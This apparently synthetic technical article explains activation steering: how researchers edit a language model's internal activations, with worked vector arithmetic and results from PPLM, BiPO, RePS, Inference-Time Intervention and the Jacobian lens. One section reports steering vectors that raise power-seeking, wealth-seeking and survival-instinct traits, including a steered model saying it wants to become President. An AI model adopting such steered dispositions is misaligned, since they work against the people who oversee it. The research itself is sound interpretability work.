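# Activation steering: editing a language model's internal activations, and what the edits reveal about its representations

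## Activations and the ways to edit them

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering numbers inside it while it runs. The weights learned in training and the user's prompt stay the same. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this on GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. Without steering, the model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". The researchers then ran the model separately on the words "Love" and "Hate", recorded its internal state partway through each run, and subtracted the "Hate" record from the "Love" record. When they added a multiple of that difference to the model's state on the original prompt, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". They picked the most compelling of three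 completions for each demonstration of this kind, so the example shows that the effect exists but is weak evidence of how often it occurs.

### What the edit acts on

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2-XL). The list it computes for one token at one layer is an activation. An activation in GPT-2-XL has 1,600 numbers, and it helps to treat it as a vector, with a length and a direction in 1,600-dimensional space.

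Each token has one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and at any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. One layer's work is then

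h (next layer) = h + attention output + MLP output

In each layer, attention moves information from one token's stream to another's, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

This design makes steering practical. A researcher can add a vector to the stream just as a layer adds its output. Elhage and colleagues point out that information persists in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. Attention can also carry it to later tokens. A single edit at one layer can therefore affect everything the model writes afterward.

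A direction is a vector without regard to its length, usually written as a vector u of length 1. The dot product h·u is the sum of the products of the matching entries of h and u. When u has length 1, the dot product is also the projection of h on u, which is how far h extends along that direction. Dividing the projection by the length of h gives the cosine of the angle between h and u. If the model has a direction for affection, for example, the projection of h on it measures how much affection the activation carries. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models encode high-level concepts as directions in activation space, but the arithmetic below works whether or not it is true.

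### Four edits, worked on one example

For a toy activation h = (2, 1) and the direction u = (0.6, 0.8), the projection of h onto u is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. So h is the sum of a part along u, 2u = (1.2, 1.6), and a remainder at right angles to u, (0.8, −0.6).

**Addition** replaces h with h + cv, where v is the steering vector and the coefficient c sets the strength of the edit. With v = u and c = 3, the result is (3.8, 3.4). A negative c reverses the direction of the edit. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues surveyed more than 130 papers in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) and found that addition was the most popular edit.

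**Ablation** removes the activation's component along u, replacing h with h − (h·u)u. In this example, that leaves (0.8, −0.6). Ablation needs no coefficient, because it always removes the whole component, whatever its size.

**Clamping** replaces h with h + (t − h·u)u, which sets the projection to a chosen value t. With t = 4 the result is (3.2, 2.6). Unlike addition, which moves every activation by the same amount, clamping moves each activation as far as needed to bring its projection to t. Ablation is clamping with t = 0.

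Some clamps act only when an activation crosses a limit. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used such a clamp to stop a model drifting into other characters. They constrained activations along Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a direction they linked to the model's usual character as a helpful assistant. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes one way to choose a limit, in this case a floor on the cosine between an activation and a direction for coherent English. The researchers recorded that cosine while the model described a concept in coherent English and again while it acted the concept out, then set the floor midway between the tails of the two distributions.

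**Rotation** turns the activation towards u and keeps its length. Turning it all the way gives ‖h‖u, where ‖h‖ is the length of h. That length is √5, about 2.24, so the result is about (1.34, 1.79). Full rotation wipes out the remainder, and with it whatever else the activation carried, so in practice researchers turn part of the way. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, write the general edit as

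‖h‖(γu + √(1 − γ²) w)

where w is the remainder scaled to length 1 and γ is the cosine that the edited activation should have with u. Setting γ = 1 gives the full rotation. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, instead rotate activations by any chosen angle within one fixed plane. They also show that, if length does not matter, ablation amounts to a rotation to 90 degrees from u.

| Edit | Formula | Result | Projection on u | Length |
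|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | h | (2, 1) | 2 | 2.24 |
| Addition, c = 3 | h + cu | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 | 5.10 |
| Ablation | h − (h·u)u | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1 |
| Clamping, t = 4 | h + (t − h·u)u | (3.2, 2.6) | 4 | 4.12 |
| Full rotation | ‖h‖u | (1.34, 1.79) | 2.24 | 2.24 |

Addition changes both the direction and the length of an activation. In the example, it narrows the angle between h and u from about 27 degrees to 11 and more than doubles the length. Aparin and Gaintseva tested which of the two mattered for representing concepts, using seven models and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from activations. The probes did nearly as well when all activations were scaled to the same length, but close to chance when they were given only the length, so the concepts were in the angle. Length still mattered for fluency.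 At a strong setting (γ = 0.7), letting activations grow by 20 per cent, rather than holding their length constant, gave the lowest perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) in every test split.

### The choices every method makes

Besides the type of edit, the researcher has to choose a layer, the token positions to edit, a coefficient (or its equivalent) and a source for the vector.

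*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) shows all of these in one set-up. It takes the average activation on one group of test items minus the average on the rest, scales the difference to length 1, multiplies it by a coefficient, and adds the result at layer 40, at every token position. The sign of the coefficient sets the direction of the push. A run with the coefficient at zero checks that the set-up has not altered the outputs.

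No single layer works best for every vector. Turner and colleagues generally had the most success in the middle layers, but their "Love" vector worked best at layer 6 and a vector for conspiracy theories at layer 23. They added vectors at the start of the prompt and found that later positions gave stronger steering, but editing the last position reliably broke the syntax, perhaps because the model had no chance to process the change. Wehner and colleagues report that editing every token during generation can be more effective than editing one, but does more damage to the model's other abilities.

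The coefficient is the easiest of these numbers to misread, because its effect depends on the lengths of the vector it multiplies and the activation it changes. *Steering Awareness* (2025) keeps its vectors at whatever length the data produce, and rescales them to a common length only when comparing extraction methods. Vu and Nguyen show that activations tend to get longer from layer to layer, so a coefficient that works at one layer may be far too weak or too strong at another. On GPT-2-XL, a vector made from "Anger" minus "Calm" worked at a coefficient of 10, even though this made it nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to. Turner and colleagues estimate that about 90 per cent of the next layer's input then came from the steering vector.

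A researcher can compute the steering vector from contrasting inputs, search for it by gradient descent, or take it from a dictionary of features that another network has learned. Small details can determine whether the edit works. On GPT-2-XL, for example, adding the activations for "Love" without subtracting those for "Hate" left the continuation as hostile as before.

An edit has many settings, so researchers can easily tune it until it works on the prompts meant to test it. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) guard against this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* by fixing the direction, layer, position and strength before they run any test.

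### How steering differs from prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting changes a model's input, and fine-tuning, which is further training, changes its weights. Steering changes the activations and leaves the input and weights as they are. A user can vary an edit's coefficient continuously, which isn't possible with the words of a prompt. An operator can switch an edit on for one request and off for the next, whereas a single step of fine-tuning can alter every weight in the model. Computing a vector from two prompts also requires no training. However, Turner and colleagues doubt that steering can teach a model a new skill. Steering also requires access to activations, which companies serving models over the internet generally did not provide when Turner and colleagues wrote.

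Adding a steering vector can affect a model differently from adding a word to the prompt. Turner and colleagues compared a "weddings" vector with the word "weddings" placed in front of each sentence. Both helped GPT-2-XL predict text about weddings. The vector cut perplexity to 0.875 of its normal value, and the word cut it to 0.890. On unrelated text, the vector left perplexity almost unchanged (0.994), but the word raised it by 13 per cent. In another test, they took the difference between the model's starting vectors for "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had worked on them, and added it at layer 20. This had little or no effect on how angry the output was, so the layers in between apparently contribute much of what makes the vector work.

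An instruction in a prompt also changes activations. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured this change by taking a response written under an instruction, computing its activations with and without the instruction, and subtracting. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector with the same coefficient at every position it edits, so it is a cruder edit even when it produces a similar answer.

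### The random-vector control

Any large enough change to an activation will change the output, whatever its direction. To attribute an effect to a particular direction, a researcher has to show that a random vector of the same length does not have the same effect. The comparison works because random directions in a large space are almost always close to perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance. In 1,600 dimensions, the cosine between them typically has a magnitude of around 1/√1600, or 0.025. Adding a random vector therefore changes the activation by the same amount but barely changes its projection onto the direction being tested.

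Turner and colleagues ran this control against the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector. At a coefficient of 1, the random vector made no visible difference to the text. When scaled to the length of the coefficient-10 edit, it noticeably shifted the outputs, though they stayed about as coherent as before. Unexpectedly, across dozens of prompts, the random vector changed the model's next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did. The total change in probabilities is therefore a poor measure of steering, and a steering vector has to be compared with a random one on the behavior it was meant to change.

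Comparing steering with a random push remains a standard control. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) matches the random push to the steering push at each token position, and Gao and colleagues subtract the average effect of five random vectors from the effect of steering. Their work also shows that a vector can have a larger effect than random ones without steering the model towards the intended meaning. They built vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms, in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected", and then reassigned the letters while keeping the vectors the same. Under one reassignment, the push towards the originally favored letters fell from 4.63 to 3.00 on a log-probability scale, while the push towards the intended meaning was −0.33. Since these figures already exclude the random effect, the directions did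 matter, but in this case they had more to do with letters than with norms.

Even when a vector beats the random control, the model may not encode the concept as a direction. The vector may also fail on prompts unlike those used to build it, or change other behavior. It is also unclear whether steering could replace the fine-tuning that developers now rely on for safety. The answers to these questions depend partly on how the vector was obtained. The earliest steering methods for language models used gradient descent to find their vectors.

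## Finding the edit by gradient descent

Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. A researcher chooses a loss, a number that falls as the output improves, and calculates how a small change in each weight would affect it. The researcher then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss. The same method can find an edit to the model's activations if the researcher freezes the weights and instead adjusts a vector added to the activations.

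Early versions of this search produced an edit for a single token or sentence, while later ones produce a vector that works on many prompts.

### A new edit for every token

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, controlled the topic and sentiment of text from a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2. At the time, that kind of control usually meant fine-tuning the model or training a new one with control codes built in. Their method, PPLM, instead pairs the model with an attribute model, a small scorer that estimates how likely a text x is to have an attribute a, such as a positive tone. By Bayes' rule,

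p(x | a) ∝ p(a | x) p(x)

The language model supplies p(x), which is high for fluent text, and the attribute model supplies p(a | x). For topics, the attribute model was a list of relevant words and needed no training. For sentiment, it was a single-layer classifier with about 1,000 parameters that took GPT-2's activations as input.

PPLM edits the model's cache of keys and values. When a model processes a token, each attention layer computes a key and a value from that token's activation. At later tokens, the keys help determine how much weight each earlier token gets, and the layer adds up the values using those weights. The model stores the keys and values to avoid recomputing them. Earlier text can influence the next prediction only through this cache, so editing it changes how the text already written affects what the model writes next.

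For each new token, PPLM goes through these steps:

1. The model runs forward, and the attribute model scores the text for the attribute.
2. A backward pass computes g, the gradient of log p(a | H + ΔH), where H is the cache and ΔH is the edit, which starts at zero.
3. The edit takes a step along the gradient: ΔH ← ΔH + α g / ‖g‖^k.
4. The update repeats, for 3 to 10 steps in all.
5. The model runs again with the edited cache and samples the next token.

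Here α is the step size, and the exponent k sets how much the gradient's size affects the step's length. At k = 1 every step has length α, while at k = 0 a steeper gradient gives a longer step.

Without further constraints, this procedure soon ruins the text. Gradient steps can find activations that the small attribute model scores highly even though the words make no sense, much as tiny changes to pixels can fool an image classifier. Dathathri and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the edited next-token probabilities have moved from the original ones. They also mixed the two sets of probabilities before sampling:

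p(mixed) ∝ p(edited)^m × p(original)^(1 − m)

Values of m between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well. Because the formula multiplies the two models' probabilities, the original model can still lower a word's probability. Suppose the edited model gives a word a probability of 20 per cent and m is 0.9. Before rescaling, the result is about 15 per cent if the original model gave the word 1 per cent, but only about 6 per cent if the original model gave it one in a million.

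GPT-2 continued "The potato" with "is a pretty bad idea" when steered towards negative sentiment. Dathathri and colleagues tested PPLM on sentiment and seven topics, using human raters and automatic measures. PPLM matched and often beat a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with control codes and a GPT-2 fine-tuned for positive text. The edit may not be the only cause of such results, because PPLM can also generate several passages and keep the one the attribute model scores highest.

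PPLM is slow because every token needs several forward and backward passes. Its edits also cannot be reused, because the edit that makes one sentence positive depends on the words so far. PPLM's success therefore does not show that any single direction represents positivity.

### One vector for each sentence

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, looked for a fixed vector that would make a frozen model write a chosen sentence. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. For a sentence with tokens x₁ to x_T, they searched for the vector z that maximizes

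log p(x₁ | z) + log p(x₂ | x₁, z) + … + log p(x_T | x₁ … x_(T−1), z)

The search looks for a vector z that maximizes the log-probability of a whole sentence when z is added to the model's activations. It starts with a random vector and improves it by gradient descent. In the test, the model received only a start-of-sentence token and the vector, and chose the most probable token at each step.

Their test sentences came from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia. They scored each attempt with BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words the output shares with the target. A score of 100 means perfect recovery.

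| Where the vector enters | Tokens edited | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, before the first layer | All | 34.0 |
| Layer 6, after attention | All | 100.0 |
| Layer 6, after attention | First only | 99.8 |
| Layer 7, after the MLP | All | 100.0 |
| Layer 7, after the MLP | First only | 99.3 |
| All layers | All | 100.0 |
| All layers | First only | 91.7 |
| Output head, after the last layer | All | 6.7 |

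A vector added in the middle of the network, at the first token alone, could produce sentences of up to 128 tokens almost perfectly. Subramani and colleagues suspect that adding the vector at the embedding fails because the embedding holds only low-level information about words, and that adding it at the output head fails because so little of the model comes after it. A vector added at the output head raises the scores of the same words by the same amounts at every position, so it can favor certain words but cannot control their order.

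The search was also reliable. The researchers ran it from eight random starting points for each of 64 sentences from books. For 63 of the sentences, all eight resulting vectors recovered the text perfectly. The average of the eight vectors worked nearly as well, with a BLEU of 99.4. Vectors for the same sentence lay close together and far from those for other sentences.

However, recovering a sentence does not isolate a concept. The search optimizes for exact reproduction, so a vector for "the desserts were very bland" has to encode the desserts, the past tense and the word order along with the negative sentiment, and nothing in the search separates them. The vectors do capture some meaning, since the cosine between two vectors tracked human ratings of sentence similarity better than averages of GPT-2's final activations did. But we can't tell from one vector alone which part of it encodes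 the sentiment.

To get at sentiment, Subramani and colleagues had to compare many vectors. They found one for each of 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, averaged each group and subtracted. They then added a multiple λ of the difference to the vector of a new sentence:

z(new) = z(sentence) + λ (mean z of target sentiment − mean z of source sentiment)

"The desserts were very bland" came out unchanged with λ at 0.5 or 1, and became "the desserts were very tasty" at 1.5. Edits from positive to negative were less fluent. At 1.5, "the taste is excellent!" became repetitive text about bitter taste, and it didn't become "the taste is unpleasant" until λ reached 2. The method did about as well as autoencoders designed for this kind of editing, but techniques from unsupervised machine translation did much better.

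Gradient descent therefore supplied only the vectors to average, and the sentiment direction came from subtracting one average from the other. This cancels much of what varies from sentence to sentence and keeps what separates the two groups. The test was narrow because the model received the sentiment direction together with a vector that already specified the rest of the sentence.

### Vectors trained on preferences

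A reusable vector has to work on prompts that weren't used to make it. One way to find such a vector is to optimize a single vector over many examples of a behavior. The main alternative is a difference-in-means vector, which is the mean activation on examples with a concept minus the mean on examples without it.

One common way to make a steering vector is to show the model a multiple-choice question followed by the letter of an answer, and record the activation at the letter. This method assumes that the activation at "(A)" represents the behavior that answer A describes. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) began *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* with a weakness in this method. In one question, answer A was to keep a find of buried gold secret from the authorities. They appended "(A)", added a wealth-seeking vector, and let Llama-2-7B-chat continue. Although the letter and the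 vector both favored keeping the secret, the model wrote "I cannot recommend that you claim the wealth without telling anyone".

Their own method, bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), trains the vector on complete answers. Each training example has a question, a response that shows the target behavior and a response that shows its opposite. For either response r, define

gain(r) = log p(r | question, with the vector) − log p(r | question, without it)

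The loss is then

−log σ( β [gain(target response) − gain(opposite response)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how far the steered model moves from the original. Suppose the vector raises the log-probability of the target response by 4 and lowers that of the opposite response by 2. The difference in gains is 6, and with β = 0.1 the loss is −log σ(0.6), or about 0.44. A vector that changes nothing gives 0.69. The loss comes from direct preference optimization, a method for fine-tuning a model on pairs of better and worse answers, except that here the weights stay frozen and only the vector changes.

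The method is "bi-directional" because each training step randomly adds or subtracts the vector, and the two responses swap roles when it is subtracted. This trains the same vector to produce the behavior with a positive coefficient and its opposite with a negative one. When asked whether it would like to be President of the United States, the unsteered model declined. With a coefficient of 2 it answered "Yes, I would definitely want to become President of the United States", and with −2 it called it a bad idea.

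Cao and colleagues had GPT-4 rate open-ended answers from 1 to 4 for how strongly they showed a trait. Without steering, Llama-2-7B-chat averaged 1.67 for power-seeking. The power-seeking vector raised this to 2.38 at a coefficient of 1 and lowered it to 1.20 at −1. Across four traits, including wealth-seeking and a survival instinct, BiPO vectors moved average ratings over a wider range than difference-in-means vectors did, on this model and on Mistral-7B. BiPO also raised accuracy substantially on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, while difference-in-means vectors had little effect. The trait vectors changed scores on a general knowledge test by at most half a percentage point.

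The vectors trained on Llama-2-7B-chat also steered Vicuna-7B, which has the same architecture and is also derived from Llama 2. They steered a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on Chinese instructions too, even when the questions were in Chinese.

When Cao and colleagues added two vectors at once, each trait became stronger than it had with its own vector alone. Adding the wealth-seeking vector to the power-seeking one raised the power-seeking score from 2.38 to 2.67. That is unsurprising for two related traits, but the same happened with a vector for making things up and one for being less helpful, harmless and honest. Perhaps the vectors share a component, such as a tendency to answer "yes", that raises the score on several traits. If so, raising a trait's score would not show that the vector isolates that trait.

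### Training a vector to produce unlikely text

BiPO scores each response relative to the unsteered model, which discourages large departures from what that model would write. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the wrong constraint for steering. Someone who wants a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in answers about programming is asking for text the original model would almost never produce.

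Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), drops the comparison with the unsteered model. Write c for a response that contains the target concept and y for an ordinary response to the same instruction. With the vector added, RePS tries to increase

Δ⁺ = (β⁺ / length of c) × log p(c) − (1 / length of y) × log p(y)

Dividing by length keeps long responses from scoring badly just because they have more tokens. The weight β⁺ is at least 1 and grows when the original model assigns c a much lower probability than y, so training emphasizes the responses that are hardest to produce.

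For suppression, RePS removes the activation's component along the vector when that component is positive, rather than subtracting the vector. It trains the vector so that the model prefers y over c when this edit is applied. The full loss is −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), where Δ⁻ is the suppression counterpart of Δ⁺. RePS also varies the coefficient at random during training, which made the results less sensitive to other settings.

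Wu and colleagues compared these objectives on AxBench, a benchmark for steering. Each test set had 500 concepts. For each concept, they trained on 72 pairs of responses and tested on new instructions. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any of them is low, so a vector that produces the concept in gibberish scores poorly. The table gives results for two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model.

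| Source of the vector | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 |
| Likelihood of the steered response | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |

RePS vectors scored between 2.5 and 4 times as high as difference-in-means vectors. Vectors trained simply to maximize the likelihood of responses that contain the concept, much as Subramani and colleagues did for single sentences, achieved roughly 80 to 90 per cent of that gain without the preference objective. On the larger Gemma 3 models, RePS scored only 0.01 to 0.04 higher than the likelihood objective.

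The comparison may somewhat favor the trained vectors, because Wu and colleagues searched 72 combinations of settings for each objective they trained on Gemma 2 but took the difference-in-means scores from earlier work. Tuning alone seems unlikely to explain a gap this large, however, because they ran the same search for BiPO, which still scored below difference-in-means in three of the four columns.

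That result seems to conflict with Cao and colleagues' finding that BiPO does better, but the tasks were different. A chatbot can express some interest in wealth or power without writing anything very strange, whereas AxBench requires concepts that have no natural place in the answer. Wu and colleagues suggest that BiPO's tie to the original model limits it in such cases. Training on the desired output can beat averaging by a wide margin, depending on the loss and the task.

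Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, claims more generally that vectors found by gradient descent steer better than difference-in-means vectors while preserving the quality of the text. He cites both of these studies and his companion note, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*. His objective maximizes the likelihood of the desired responses with a KL penalty, the same kind of safeguard that PPLM used. In the terms of the companion note's title, the form of an edit is the operation applied when the model runs, such as adding one vector at one layer, and the estimator is the procedure that chose the vector. Every row in the table above has the same form, so the low difference-in-means scores show a weakness in averaging but are little evidence of the limits of adding a vector. A vector that steers better does not necessarily match a concept in the model,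 and Hewitt uses optimized vectors as counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis.

### Training on a single example

Optimization can need very little data. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) trains a vector on one example to stop vision-language models, which take images as well as text, from describing things that are not in the image. The method adds the vector to the activations of all image tokens at two neighboring layers. The vector gave consistent improvements on images and questions it had not been trained on.

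It is not obvious why this should work. The loss does not prevent the vector from depending on the particular image and question in the single training example. The same problem kept Subramani and colleagues' sentence vectors from isolating a concept. Much may depend on the choice of example. The researchers look for one near the edge of the model's knowledge, where its answers vary instead of being consistently right or consistently wrong. The evidence so far covers only one kind of error in one kind of model.

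### The Jacobian lens

Gradients can also give directions without any search. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens, which assigns a direction to every token in a model's vocabulary. Anthropic describes the direction for a word as the pattern of internal activity that makes its model Claude more likely to say that word at some later point.

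A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it records how much each number in the final activation would change after a small change to each number in an earlier one. The lens averages these tables for a given layer ℓ:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The average runs over 1,000 prompts, every token position t, and every position t′ from t onward. The sensitivities on a single prompt reflect how the model uses a concept in that context, and averaging removes these specifics to leave the model's general tendency to output words that express the concept.

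To turn a final activation into a score for a word, the model multiplies it by a list of weights for that word. Multiplying the same list by J(ℓ) gives the word's direction at layer ℓ. Suppose activations have only two numbers and the weights for "soccer" are (1, 0), so its score depends only on the first number. If the first number of the final activation equals, on average, 0.5 times the first number at layer ℓ plus 2 times the second, the direction for "soccer" at layer ℓ is (0.5, 2), mostly along the second number. An older technique, the logit lens, uses (1, 0) at every layer. The Jacobian lens and the logit lens agree closely near the end of the model, where little processing remains, but the Jacobian lens gives readable results at earlier layers where the logit lens does not.

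The researchers used these directions to edit Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The direction for "soccer" was strongly active just before the answer. When they swapped the activation's components along the "soccer" and "rugby" directions and left the rest unchanged, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials.

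They also compared the lens with vectors computed by subtraction. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting vector into a combination of 16 lens directions, which accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of its variance, and a remainder. With both parts scaled to the same size, swaps using the lens part succeeded in 59 per cent of trials and swaps using the remainder in 5 per cent. Most of a vector made by subtraction may therefore contribute little to what the model says about the concept.

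The test favors the lens, because the researchers built its directions from their effect on output words and then measured output words. Another experiment is harder to explain that way. They told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and added the direction for "lightning" while it read the user's message. The model reported lightning when its reply reached the point of naming the thought, but not earlier, so the direction had made the concept available without forcing the model to say it.

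A Jacobian can also yield directions that are not associated with a particular word. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (Ayyub and Strand) uses the Jacobian between two layers to find the directions in which a small push at the earlier layer causes the largest change at the later one. This takes only about 15 forward passes for each pair of layers. The calculation does not involve a target behavior, so a researcher has to steer with each direction to learn what it does.

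In its basic form, the Jacobian lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. It may not suit every model, as *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports. Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, built steering vectors for the small model Qwen3-1.7B from the lens directions of a few relevant words. The vectors worked well for simple behaviors such as writing in capital letters, but they were brittle and tended to cause hallucinations for complex behaviors that a few words could not capture.

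## Computing the edit from contrasting prompts

Subramani and colleagues used gradient descent to find 200 vectors, then averaged them in two groups and subtracted one average from the other to get a sentiment direction. In 2023 several groups skipped the gradient descent and subtracted activations recorded on contrasting texts. This needs only forward passes, so any machine that can run the model can also compute the vector.

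Three methods from that year differ mainly in how many examples they use, where they read the activations and where they add the result.

### Activation addition

Turner and colleagues used a single pair of prompts. Their method, activation addition, produced the "Love" minus "Hate" edit and has four steps:

1. The researcher writes two prompts and pads the shorter one with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
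2. The model runs on each prompt, and the researcher records the activation at every token position at one layer.
3. The researcher subtracts the second set of activations from the first, position by position, and multiplies the result by a coefficient.
4. The model runs on the user's prompt up to the same layer. The researcher adds the scaled differences to its activations, starting at the first token, and the run continues.

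Step 3 gives a short sequence of vectors, one for each position. An activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so any opening words that the two prompts share have identical activations, which cancel. For "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" minus "The Eiffel Tower is in France", the difference is nonzero only at the last word. When that difference was added at layer 24 with a coefficient of 10, GPT-2-XL continued "To see the eiffel tower, people flock to" with "the Vatican".

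ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, pointed out that subtracting the second prompt's activation had no principled justification. One likely reason the subtraction helps is that activations have a lot in common whatever the text is about. Suppose the activation for "Love" is (10, 3) and the one for "Hate" is (10, −3). Adding (10, 3) mostly changes the first number, which has nothing to do with love. Adding the difference, (0, 6), changes only the second. The choice of second prompt matters too. When Turner and colleagues wanted a neutral one, repeated spaces worked best and the end-of-text token worked notably badly.

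Their most thorough test on GPT-2-XL used the vector for "weddings" minus a space. They added it at each layer in turn and checked whether the text contained words such as "bride" or "marry". The vector had an effect even at the first layer and worked best at layer 6, where over 90 per cent of completions mentioned weddings, against about 2 per cent without steering. Their usual prompt for wedding demonstrations was "I went up to my friend and said", chosen because it gave the model an opening to mention weddings. In a separate test, they steered towards a range of topics from the neutral prompt "Did you know that". At a coefficient of 2, the share of completions on the target topic rose by 5 to 20 per cent for most topics and by less for "art".

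In later tests on newer models, they used the "Love" minus "Hate" vector to make text less toxic and to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. Automatic classifiers scored the results. Disfluency in the table is the text's perplexity under a separate GPT-3 model, so lower is better.

| Test | Model | Score, unsteered | Score, steered | Disfluency, unsteered | Disfluency, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
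| Toxicity (lower is better) | OPT | 0.134 | 0.112 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | LLaMA-3 | 0.114 | 0.108 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Negative to positive | OPT | 0.445 | 0.564 | 9.38 | 20.95 |
| Negative to positive | LLaMA-3 | 0.417 | 0.669 | 6.09 | 15.2 |
| Positive to negative | OPT | 0.175 | 0.432 | 8.95 | 24.2 |
| Positive to negative | LLaMA-3 | 0.138 | 0.268 | 5.8 | 8.6 |

The vector cut OPT's toxicity by about 16 per cent and raised its disfluency by 55 per cent. The best competing method on OPT was PREADD, which adjusts next-token probabilities instead of activations and reached a toxicity of 0.122 with a disfluency of 56.6. The difference in fluency is hard to interpret because Turner and colleagues took PREADD's figures from an earlier paper, which sampled from all words and used a different model to score fluency. Turner and colleagues sampled only from the most likely words,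 which tends to produce more fluent text.

They also claim the best result for turning negative reviews positive, based on LLaMA-3. On OPT, a version of PREADD succeeded more often (0.624 against 0.564), though again with much higher disfluency.

A single pair is also unreliable. Turner and colleagues tried contrast pairs until they found ones that worked, but some of those, including the anger and Eiffel Tower vectors, failed on Llama-1-13B. They also tried to make GPT-2-XL scream after every mention of a goose, using a prompt that described the habit, and got broken sentences. With only one pair, the vector includes every accidental difference between the two prompts at full strength.

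### Inference-Time Intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) edited a small part of LLaMA-7B to make it more truthful. They worked from 5,918 labeled examples, which they made by pairing each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA with its listed true and false answers.

Attention in each layer consists of separate heads. Each head gathers information from earlier tokens into a small vector, which the layer then maps into the residual stream. LLaMA-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. Li and colleagues recorded every head's output at the last token of each question and answer, and trained one probe per head to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance. The best, on a head in layer 14, correctly classified 83.3 per cent of the examples held back from training.

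They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model writes, the method shifts each of these heads at every new token:

head output → head output + α σ θ

Here θ is the direction from the average false answer to the average true one, scaled to length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of that head's outputs along θ. The strength α is the same for every head, so multiplying by σ makes the push proportional to how much each head normally varies along θ. The chosen strength is α = 15, a very large push that moves each selected head's output 15 standard deviations along its direction.

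Editing only the chosen heads scored 42.3, compared with 35.4 for editing every head, with each approach at its best strength. The score is the percentage of answers judged true multiplied by the percentage judged informative, so a model can't do well by answering "I have no comment" to everything.

The choice of direction mattered as much:

| Direction | Score | Shift in ordinary predictions (KL) |
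|---|---|---|
| No edit | 30.5 | 0 |
| Random | 31.2 | 0.02 |
| Found without true/false labels | 33.4 | 0.06 |
| Probe's own weights | 34.8 | 0.06 |
| Difference in means | 42.3 | 0.27 |

The probes had found the right heads, but their weights made poor steering directions. A probe is trained to separate two groups, and the numbers that separate them most cleanly need not be the ones that differ most. Suppose true and false answers differ on average by 3 on one number and by 0.5 on another, but the first has a standard deviation of 3 and the second has one of 0.1. A probe will rely almost entirely on the second number. Steering along the probe's weights therefore barely changes the first number, where true and false answers differ most, while steering along the difference in means changes it substantially. But the table also shows that the difference in means disturbed the model's predictions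 on ordinary web text more than four times as much as the probe direction did.

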